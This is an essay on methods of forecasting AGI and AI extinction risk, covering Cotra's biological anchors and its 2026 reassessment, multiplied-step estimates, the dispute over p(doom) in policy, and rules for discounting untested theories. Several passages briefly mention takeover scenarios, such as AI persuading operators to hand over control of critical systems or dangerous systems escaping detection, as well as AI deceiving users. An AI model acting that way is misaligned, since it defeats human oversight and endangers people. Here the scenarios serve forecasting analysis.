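Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took around 10^23 FLOP to train. To estimate what a transformative system would take, she started with the human brain, which she thought performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed an artificial system would need about ten times as much to do the same work, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the connections in a brain.

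Larger networks need more training examples, and experiments with existing networks gave Cotra a formula for how many. The computation for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the FLOP the system uses for each second of human-speed thought, D is the number of examples it needs, and H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of thought go into each example. H depends on how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A system that answers customers' calls can learn mostly from the next few words, so its horizon may be only seconds. But some human abilities evolved because they paid off over years, and a system might need similarly long examples to acquire them.

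Cotra considered values of the horizon length, H, from one second to several years plausible, and said H was her largest source of uncertainty. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year increases the requirement by a factor of about 30 million. Her median estimates ranged from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 FLOP for long ones.

Cotra based three of her six "anchors" on these short, medium and long horizons, and gave those three the most weight. For another, she assumed that the system would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining two used the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. She averaged the six and assigned a 10% probability to all of them being too low.

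The other inputs turn this requirement into a date. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and eventually up to 1% of a leading economy's annual output. Better algorithms would also get more out of each FLOP. Multiplying the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computation. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, it takes d/log₁₀(g) years to grow by d powers of ten. If g is 3.6, for example, it takes about 22 years to grow by twelve powers of ten. Cotra's model gave a later date than this formula would because spending could not keep growing so quickly.

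According to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

### Whether the brain constrains the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that comparisons with biology reveal almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. A brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough when arranged the way evolution arranged it, but engineers will arrange it differently, and nobody knows how much they will need. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky says that people have long made such estimates, and that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another that puts AGI 30 years away. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant.

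Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model was better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Used as a bound, the model doesn't have to assume that the first transformative system will come from the machine learning of 2020. If machine learning would work once there is enough computation, a better method could only make the date earlier. This is a good answer to the complaint that the model assumes one method, but it makes the forecast much less informative. A limit on how late the system will arrive is little help in estimating how early it might arrive, and even the limit is only as good as the guess about how much computation is enough.

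By early 2026 several of the inputs could be checked, and Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, which was impressive because she had in effect predicted the huge growth in data centers. She had been badly wrong about algorithms, expecting them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year when the measured figure was about 3 times. Mostly for this reason, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had forecast.

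Cotra said she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark would probably be faster than progress toward a transformative system. Later research suggested a faster rate instead. It found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on tasks at the limit of what AI can do, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

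This error in the growth rate mattered more than a very large error in the anchors would have. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by less than two years. Raising the rate to 10.7 times a year closes the gap of twelve powers of ten in about 12 years instead of 22. Alexander found that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 successor model, the estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

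Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late. He had argued that AGI would come sooner either because existing methods would produce results quickly or because people would invent better ones, and so far the first seems to be happening. But he also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks that none had as of early 2026. The anchors remain untested because nobody can measure how much computation a transformative system needs before one exists. Alexander admits that the average of the six anchors may look sensible only by luck.

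The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as the dates Alexander considered typical by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had noticed a few years earlier that Cotra used a wide range of values for the computation required but single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. This is a likely reason for the narrow forecast, since a range for the rate of algorithmic improvement would have spread it over more dates, including earlier ones.

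### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the question to be whether AI could do nearly all valuable human work by then, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They broke this into ten events and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

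| Event by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
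| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions do not prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

The forecast is low mainly because of the technical steps. Even if nothing could go wrong with regulation, war, disease or the economy, it would be only 1.1%. The lowest probability, 16% for cost, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. AGI would therefore be affordable only if it needed much less computation than a brain, which they considered possible but not likely.

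None of the probabilities in the table looks outrageous, and most are above 50%, but a product of ten numbers is very sensitive to small changes in the same direction. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Someone who gives every step 90% instead of 60% therefore gets a forecast more than 50 times higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, and invite readers to enter their own estimates.

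One objection is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but people find this hard to do. Suppose AI requires ten steps, and it is equally likely to be fairly easy, with each step having a 90% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 30% chance. Someone who considers any one step alone will correctly give it 60%, and multiplying ten such probabilities gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, or half of the 35% chance they would have if AI were fairly easy. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the probability should rise from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second, 84% for the third and nearly 90% by the last.

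Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of this problem and say they avoided it. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also thought that some of the later dangers would be greater in such a world, since a country might go to war because a rival had invented AGI. A critic therefore has to show that particular numbers are too low, not just that the steps are correlated. One such number is perhaps the 60% for robots, since by then cheap machines could help design them.

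Another objection is that a list of necessary steps can leave out other routes. If there is a 40% chance of completing a step and an independent 40% chance of finding a way around it, the chance of getting past it is 64%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover any kind of algorithm, and that they rule out only computers that do not use ordinary chips. But their second step is open to doubt, because a machine that learned a job as slowly as a person does could still be useful if its owner copied it a million times, though the slow training would have to start early to meet the 2043 deadline.

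How a forecast is broken into parts can change the result. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 95% can put an almost certain event at only 36% by dividing it into 20 steps. The same forecaster could put an almost impossible event at 64% by listing 20 independent ways it could happen and giving each 5%.

### Why the answers differ

The forecasts differ partly because they ask different questions. Cotra asked when a company might be able to afford to train a transformative system, which could happen many years before robots and AI could do nearly all human work for $25 an hour. Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require robots. The forecasts also differ because of how the models are structured. Cotra's has no separate steps for war, regulation or the invention of new algorithms, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply by a probability for each.

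The forecasts also disagree about the same quantities. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10^20 to 10^21, at least 100,000 times higher. If they had used Cotra's figure, their 16% would have been much higher. Nobody can settle the disagreement by measurement, because the answer depends on which details of a brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce.

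The inputs backed by good data mostly concern the resources that go into AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND conclude that trends in computation, investment and the effect of scale on performance can help predict progress. But they found that experts often disagree widely about the date of AGI, even when they are colleagues with much the same background and have studied the same evidence.

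There is much less data on how resources turn into abilities than on what the resources cost. Price records can show how much computation a billion dollars will buy in a given year, but not whether a system needs examples that last a second or a year. Forecasters have to judge that themselves, and in Cotra's model that choice alone changes the computation required by a factor of 30 million. Davidson's first-trial probability is also a judgment, as is the 60% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to inventing the algorithms, an estimate they introduce with the words "Hard to say."

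## The case for requiring direct evidence

People who want direct evidence see little reason to trust a probability made by multiplying ten guesses together, because the result is also a guess. They disagree about how to treat such estimates. The strictest reject any number without support from data or a tested method. Others would let researchers publish unsupported numbers but would not let governments rely on them. The most lenient will consider a theoretical argument but let it change their minds only slightly.

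A machine-learning researcher defends the strict view in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. The philosopher Toby Ord started an estimate of AI risk from the general view of experts, which he took to be roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. The researcher imagines another expert putting the chance at 0.00001%. Neither number comes from counts or simulations, so hearing both would tell an audience only how confident each speaker felt. An argument is more useful because someone can find a mistake in it.

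Scott Alexander argues against this view with a story about a president who hears that a flying saucer will land within a day. No statistical model covers the situation, but the president would surely alert the military and not the banana plantations, and Alexander thinks this choice implies a judgment of probability. The researcher replies that the president could rule out alerting the plantations by criticism alone, because it would accomplish nothing. But that criticism is itself a judgment about what is likely to happen, and it is hard to see how anyone could criticize a plan without making such judgments. The strict view is therefore more convincing as an objection to precise figures than to the judgments behind them. It is also compatible with acting on AI risk. The researcher supports spending time and money on it, because the case for doing nothing did not survive criticism.

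Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the middle position. They republished *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026 because they think "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity, now influences public debate and policy more than ever. They object specifically to forecasts of the risk of extinction from AI. In their new preface, they call quantitative forecasting in general a good thing, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. They also encourage forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

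### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a skeptic: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a model, or by asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Induction needs a reference class, and people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine and whether people would lose control of it.

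Deduction needs a reliable model. In Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at two-thirds. The burglar is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon and has already smashed four. He carried on after the third, so the jewel was in one of the other three. He will strike again unless he found it in the fourth. The answer is exact because Holmes assumes that everything else about the burglar is predictable.

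The estimate for asteroids combines induction from the count of small impacts with deduction from the physics that links size to frequency. Suppose a modest impact happens once a year, and impacts become eight times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy. An impact with a million times the energy would then happen about once in 260,000 years. If the true factor were seven or nine instead of eight, the answer would be about 120,000 or 530,000 years. The estimate changes by a factor of only about two, even though it extends the data across six powers of ten. Scientists have also used data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

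Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Cotra's forecast depends on a guess about how long each training example must be. Even a perfect estimate of the computation required would show only when somebody might build the system, not whether people could control it.

Some models do address control. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a calculation in which four layers of safety protect humanity. AI progress might stall for technical reasons, people might ban the research, powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so

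risk = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every f is 50%, the risk is 6%, and if every f is 90%, the risk is 66%. The multiplication is correct, but there are no data from which to estimate any of the four inputs.

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Asteroids approach the Earth regardless of what people do, so astronomers can first calculate the risk if nobody responds, then estimate how much a response would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask. Any probability of extinction from AI therefore includes a forecast of how careful people will be.

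That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that subjective estimates still need past cases or a model behind them, and that calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates of extinction risk from AI given by AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones given by superforecasters. Few participants had used quantitative models of that risk. Some imagined that AI would persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and others that it would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

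Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but it doesn't show that all the estimates are equally bad. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer those from superforecasters to those from AI experts, because training in forecasting has improved accuracy on other subjects. That is a modest inference from indirect evidence, the kind a Bayesian would make.

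### What a track record can reveal

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because success at forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can forecast an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is no better evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

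Even if the skill did carry over, an ordinary record would reveal almost nothing about how someone handles very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's judge needs about a hundred million forecasts because the two forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1%, give different answers on only one question in a hundred. On those questions the accurate forecaster's logarithmic score is better by an average of 0.0025, which makes the advantage across all questions 0.000025 per forecast. Luck typically moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.3. Averaging over N forecasts divides the effect of luck by √N, so luck becomes as small as the advantage only when

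N ≈ (0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

Under the Brier score, the advantage is about 0.0000003 per forecast, and the same calculation gives a trillion forecasts. The required number rises quickly as ε, the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, gets smaller. It is proportional to 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

However, the calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores almost equally, so roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A judge who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million. If the 1% figures were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

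Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call the systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable", because a test designed for the purpose could detect it, even though an ordinary track record will not. The test would have to use rare events that people can observe, such as freak weather or unusual accidents, and someone might judge those well but still be badly wrong about extinction.

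Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage people to overstate rare risks. A forecast of zero permanently ruins a logarithmic score if the event happens, while a forecast of 1% when the truth is one in a million loses only about 0.01 on average. A forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities may therefore report a number near the top of the range. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, the best number to report is the average, 0.34%, which is more than 30 times the middle value. But the average is the probability of the event given everything the person believes, so reporting it isn't really a bias, and it is the right number for a decision that depends on how likely the event is.

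### What a government can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument, which would apply even if some forecasters had good judgment. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone can ignore published odds for the Kentucky Derby, so the person who publishes them owes nobody an explanation. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes one to the people who would have used them, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk would not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept extinction forecasts in academic research and in companies' own decisions, but not as grounds for public policy.

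Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers help officials understand the risk. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% chance of doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep that label for figures about a thousand times lower.

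The best reply to the argument about freedom is that it applies to allowing AI systems as well as restricting them. If a system could kill people who never agreed to its construction, a government that allows it also exposes them to danger based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, namely that the system is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader objected, people who think nobody can estimate this risk are in a poor position to say which policies would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop that claim and keep the rest of their argument.

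### When a plausible mechanism fails

Medicine has a famous example of a plausible theory that failed a direct test. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These can turn into a chaotic rhythm that causes sudden death. Several companies developed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs would save lives.

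The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

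The theory correctly predicted that the drugs would suppress the extra beats, which doctors could easily observe, but it was wrong that this would keep patients alive. A radical empiricist can argue that a theory about AI may likewise predict some early developments correctly and still be wrong about the outcome that matters.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes two interpretations of the case. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that doctors should not rely on reasoning about a mechanism that is complex and poorly understood. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, replies that many experts had doubted the treatment before the trial. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The drug companies and the US regulator organized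 a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. Its leader, who had the companies' support, prevented critics from properly discussing the theory, and the regulator agreed to accept the suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence.

If Holman is right, the mistake was to treat a disputed theory as settled, and a good Bayesian would not have made it. Someone who gave the theory a 60% chance of being right would have had a strong reason to run the trial before millions of pills were sold. But this defense works only if people who reason from theory know how uncertain they should be, and many doctors evidently did not.

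Doctors also need some theory to apply trial results to new patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a medical review, criticizes doctors for extending the result of CAST to other heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial enrolled only recent heart attack survivors. Whether the drug would also harm someone with a different heart disease depends on why it killed patients in the trial, which the researchers did not know.

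### What makes a mechanism trustworthy

The usual reply to demands for a trial is that nobody needs one to know that parachutes work. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. The paper was a joke about people who accept only randomized trials as evidence. Other researchers later ran such a trial with volunteers who jumped from small aircraft parked on the ground, and ENTtoday (2019) reports that parachutes gave no significant benefit. A reader needs to know something about falling to see why this result does not apply to a jump from 10,000 feet.

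Doctors often compare treatments to parachutes when the comparison doesn't fit. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, found 35 articles that compared a medical practice to a parachute or used the parachute argument to defend it. They point out that a parachute raises the chance of survival from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and that few medical treatments come close. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, looked at treatments whose benefits were obvious without a randomized trial. The effects were large compared with the normal variation in the illness and appeared quickly compared with its natural course. In the cases they examined in detail, the treatment often changed the rate of the outcome more than tenfold, which bias in the data could not easily explain.

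The parachute example is weaker support for theory-based forecasting than it looks, because people have seen what happens to those who fall with and without one. This is direct evidence, even if nobody assigned the parachutes at random. The first parachute jump is a better comparison. The jumper had no record of successful jumps to rely on, but could drop weights under a canopy, measure how fast they landed, and compare this with falls that people had survived. The jumper could check each step in the reasoning separately under conditions close to those of the jump, and there were few other ways for the fall to cause harm.

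Doctors knew that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often, but the theory behind the heart drugs also assumed, without testing, that suppressing those beats would prevent the deaths and that the drugs had no other dangerous effects. The asteroid estimate is more like the first parachute jump, since scientists can check most steps of the estimate against smaller impacts and explosions.

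Researchers can test some steps in theories of extinction from AI. They can measure how performance improves with computation and check whether existing systems deceive their users. But they have not seen how a system far more capable than its overseers would behave if it had a real chance to take control. Predicting that behavior is like inferring that a drug will reduce deaths because it reduces extra heartbeats. The prediction may be right, but success in the earlier steps does little to confirm it.

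### Whether anyone can foresee new knowledge

Some empiricists object to any attempt to forecast radical technologies. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences it. He reasoned that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could would know it already. New inventions depend on new knowledge, so the argument seems to rule out forecasting them.

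Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper has merely defined future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet. People may still be able to predict something about what others will come to know. For example, some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Similarly, a mathematician can estimate that an open conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved next year without any idea of the proof.

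Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts of what an invention will do. A machine's effects depend on how it works, so a forecaster who doesn't know the design has to make claims that would hold for most of the designs that might succeed. Popper doesn't show that this is impossible, but it is much harder than predicting that someone will eventually build the machine.

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar position from history. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thinks that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is easier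 to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. Cowen has funded some AI safety work but wanted development to go ahead.

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that complete uncertainty about something is no reason to think it safe. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, and few people would feel safe. Counting past cases does not settle the matter. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity, but Alexander can also list about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor among the ancestors of modern humans. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving extinction a 1% share does not help either, since anyone could lower that share by adding harmless possibilities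 to the list.

This is a good reply to Cowen, but Alexander then says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule has the same fault as the list of a hundred possibilities. A person might be totally uncertain whether the aliens will attack, trade or fly past, but cannot give 50% to each. Total uncertainty does not justify a high or a low probability, so Cowen needs some other reason for calling extinction a distant possibility.

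Cowen has since asked people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, responds that such people had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, and that following tips such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. That is some evidence that they understood how important AI would become, but it is little evidence about extinction, which no investor could benefit from predicting correctly because they would not survive to spend the money.

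The philosopher David Hume made a more general case for empiricism in the eighteenth century, arguing that people discover causes and effects only through experience. Someone who had never come across fire could not work out that it burns. By the same argument, nobody can work out how a superintelligent machine would behave just by thinking about superintelligence. Hume also warned people not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. An empiricist who follows him can still consider theories about AI, but will give them little weight and put more effort into experiments on existing systems.

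Hume's argument is also a problem for empiricists. He argued that reason cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. If he is right, reason also cannot prove that future AI systems will resemble present ones. People who expect this resemblance are relying on experience with systems that differ from the ones they want to predict. Those who expect trouble also draw on experience, including cases in which people exploited others who had less power or a computer program achieved its goal in an unintended way. Both sides have to explain why their cases are similar enough to the new one.

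Following Hume's advice can make a forecaster more worried or less. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of destroying humanity should become less confident of disaster after admitting how little experience bears on the question. But someone who puts the chance at one in a million is claiming to know a great deal about a machine that nobody has seen, and should raise that estimate.

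## How far to discount an untested theory

Most people who distrust a theory about a new technology still give it some chance of being right, so they have to decide how far it should change their forecast. There are several rules for deciding this, and they can give very different answers, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how theories go wrong.

### Weighting by precision

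In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, criticized donors who choose charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar does. Although such a calculation may be as likely to be too low as too high, error is a likely reason if it puts one charity far above the rest. Karnofsky argued that donors should move that charity's figure back toward what charities usually achieve.

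The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate had a similar problem with beers that few people had reviewed. In 2011 it treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scored (5 + 10 × 3.66)/11, or 3.78, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates toward the average.

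Forecasts don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky's version uses standard deviations, which measure how far off an estimate typically is. If the prior is m₀ with standard deviation s₀, and the new estimate is m₁ with standard deviation s₁, then

combined estimate = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Suppose we estimate from a reference class that a technology will take 40 years, with a standard deviation of 10, and from a theory that it will take 10 years, with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so if we weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the reference class gets four times the weight of the theory. The combined estimate is (4 × 40 + 10)/5, or 34 years.

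If the two standard deviations were swapped, the answer would be 16 years, so it matters greatly who sets them. Past cases can supply the first, once somebody has chosen the cases. The second is much harder to estimate, because an untested theory has no record of past errors.

A reader of Karnofsky's post showed how much the spread in cost-effectiveness matters, even for charities. Suppose a calculation puts a charity among the best 5%, at $100 per life saved. If the cost per life saved varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If it varies by a factor of 10, the typical charity spends about $260.

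Karnofsky accepts that people can rarely put reasonable numbers on these inputs. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others criticize it than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes the use of Bayesian adjustment to correct for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. The adjustment works if the prior is right, but someone who doubts their estimates has little reason to trust their prior more.

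The formula still shows what would justify a smaller discount. If four theories each predicted 10 years with a standard deviation of 20, and their errors were independent, together they would get as much weight as the reference class and bring the estimate down to 25 years. Four theories that all assumed progress depends on computation would count for much less, since one mistake could make them all wrong.

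### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Shrinkage treats a theory like an imprecise instrument whose readings are too high or too low. A theory can also be so wrong that its answer carries no information. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

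P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

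The same reasoning applies to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist involved in the safety assessment spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if that figure were a trillion times higher, a sensible reader's estimate would not change, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is much larger.

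Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in medical research as evidence of how often arguments fail. It suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. The risk is higher for long arguments. One safety argument for an earlier collider took around 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The mistake can be in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model.

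The formula raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Suppose a theory implies a 90% chance that a machine will arrive by some date. A skeptic gives the theory a 50% chance of being sound, and would give the machine a 5% chance if the theory is unsound. The skeptic's forecast should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5%, or 47.5%. Even if the skeptic gave the theory only a 10% chance of being sound, the forecast should still be 13.5%.

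The 5% is the hardest input to justify. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and correcting the flaw can even raise the estimated probability of the event. Cotra's model, for instance, was badly wrong about algorithms, but correcting it moved the forecast date earlier. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what probability to use when an argument fails. The obvious way to estimate it is from a reference class, but choosing one is again a problem.

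From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the related habit of giving any unprecedented disaster a probability of at least 1%. The chance that 40 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a trillion, and the essay argues that such a figure should be raised only if there is contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method, not just because human reasoning is fallible. The essay is right that fallibility doesn't justify a fixed minimum of 1%, but the coins are a poor example, because even a one in a billion chance that somebody has supplied 40 double-headed coins would be about a thousand times the chance of 40 heads from fair ones.

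A second argument can reduce the discount if it would still hold when the first failed. The main argument that black holes made by the collider would be harmless was that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, physicists could argue that stable black holes would keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If that was wrong too, dense stars would have captured such black holes and would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of whether the others failed, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

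### Where the two rules conflict

Shrinkage and the allowance for a mistaken argument can produce very different forecasts from the same theory. In the earlier example, the forecast was 40 years from the reference class and 10 from the theory. If both forecasts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, shrinkage gives a combined forecast with a mean of 34 years and a standard deviation of about 9. The chance of arrival within ten years is then 0.4%, compared with 50% under the theory alone. Someone who instead gives the theory a 50% chance of being sound, and otherwise relies on the reference class, gets about 25%.

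Karnofsky and Ord argued about this in the comments on the 2011 post. Karnofsky had used the example of a stranger who threatens enormous harm unless someone hands over a little money. The claimed harm is X, measured in units of the standard deviation of what a person's actions usually achieve. If the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, the value of giving in under shrinkage is X/(X² + 1), which gets smaller as the threat grows. If the person instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty, the value is 0.0001X, which grows without limit. When X is a million, the first method gives about one millionth and the second gives 100.

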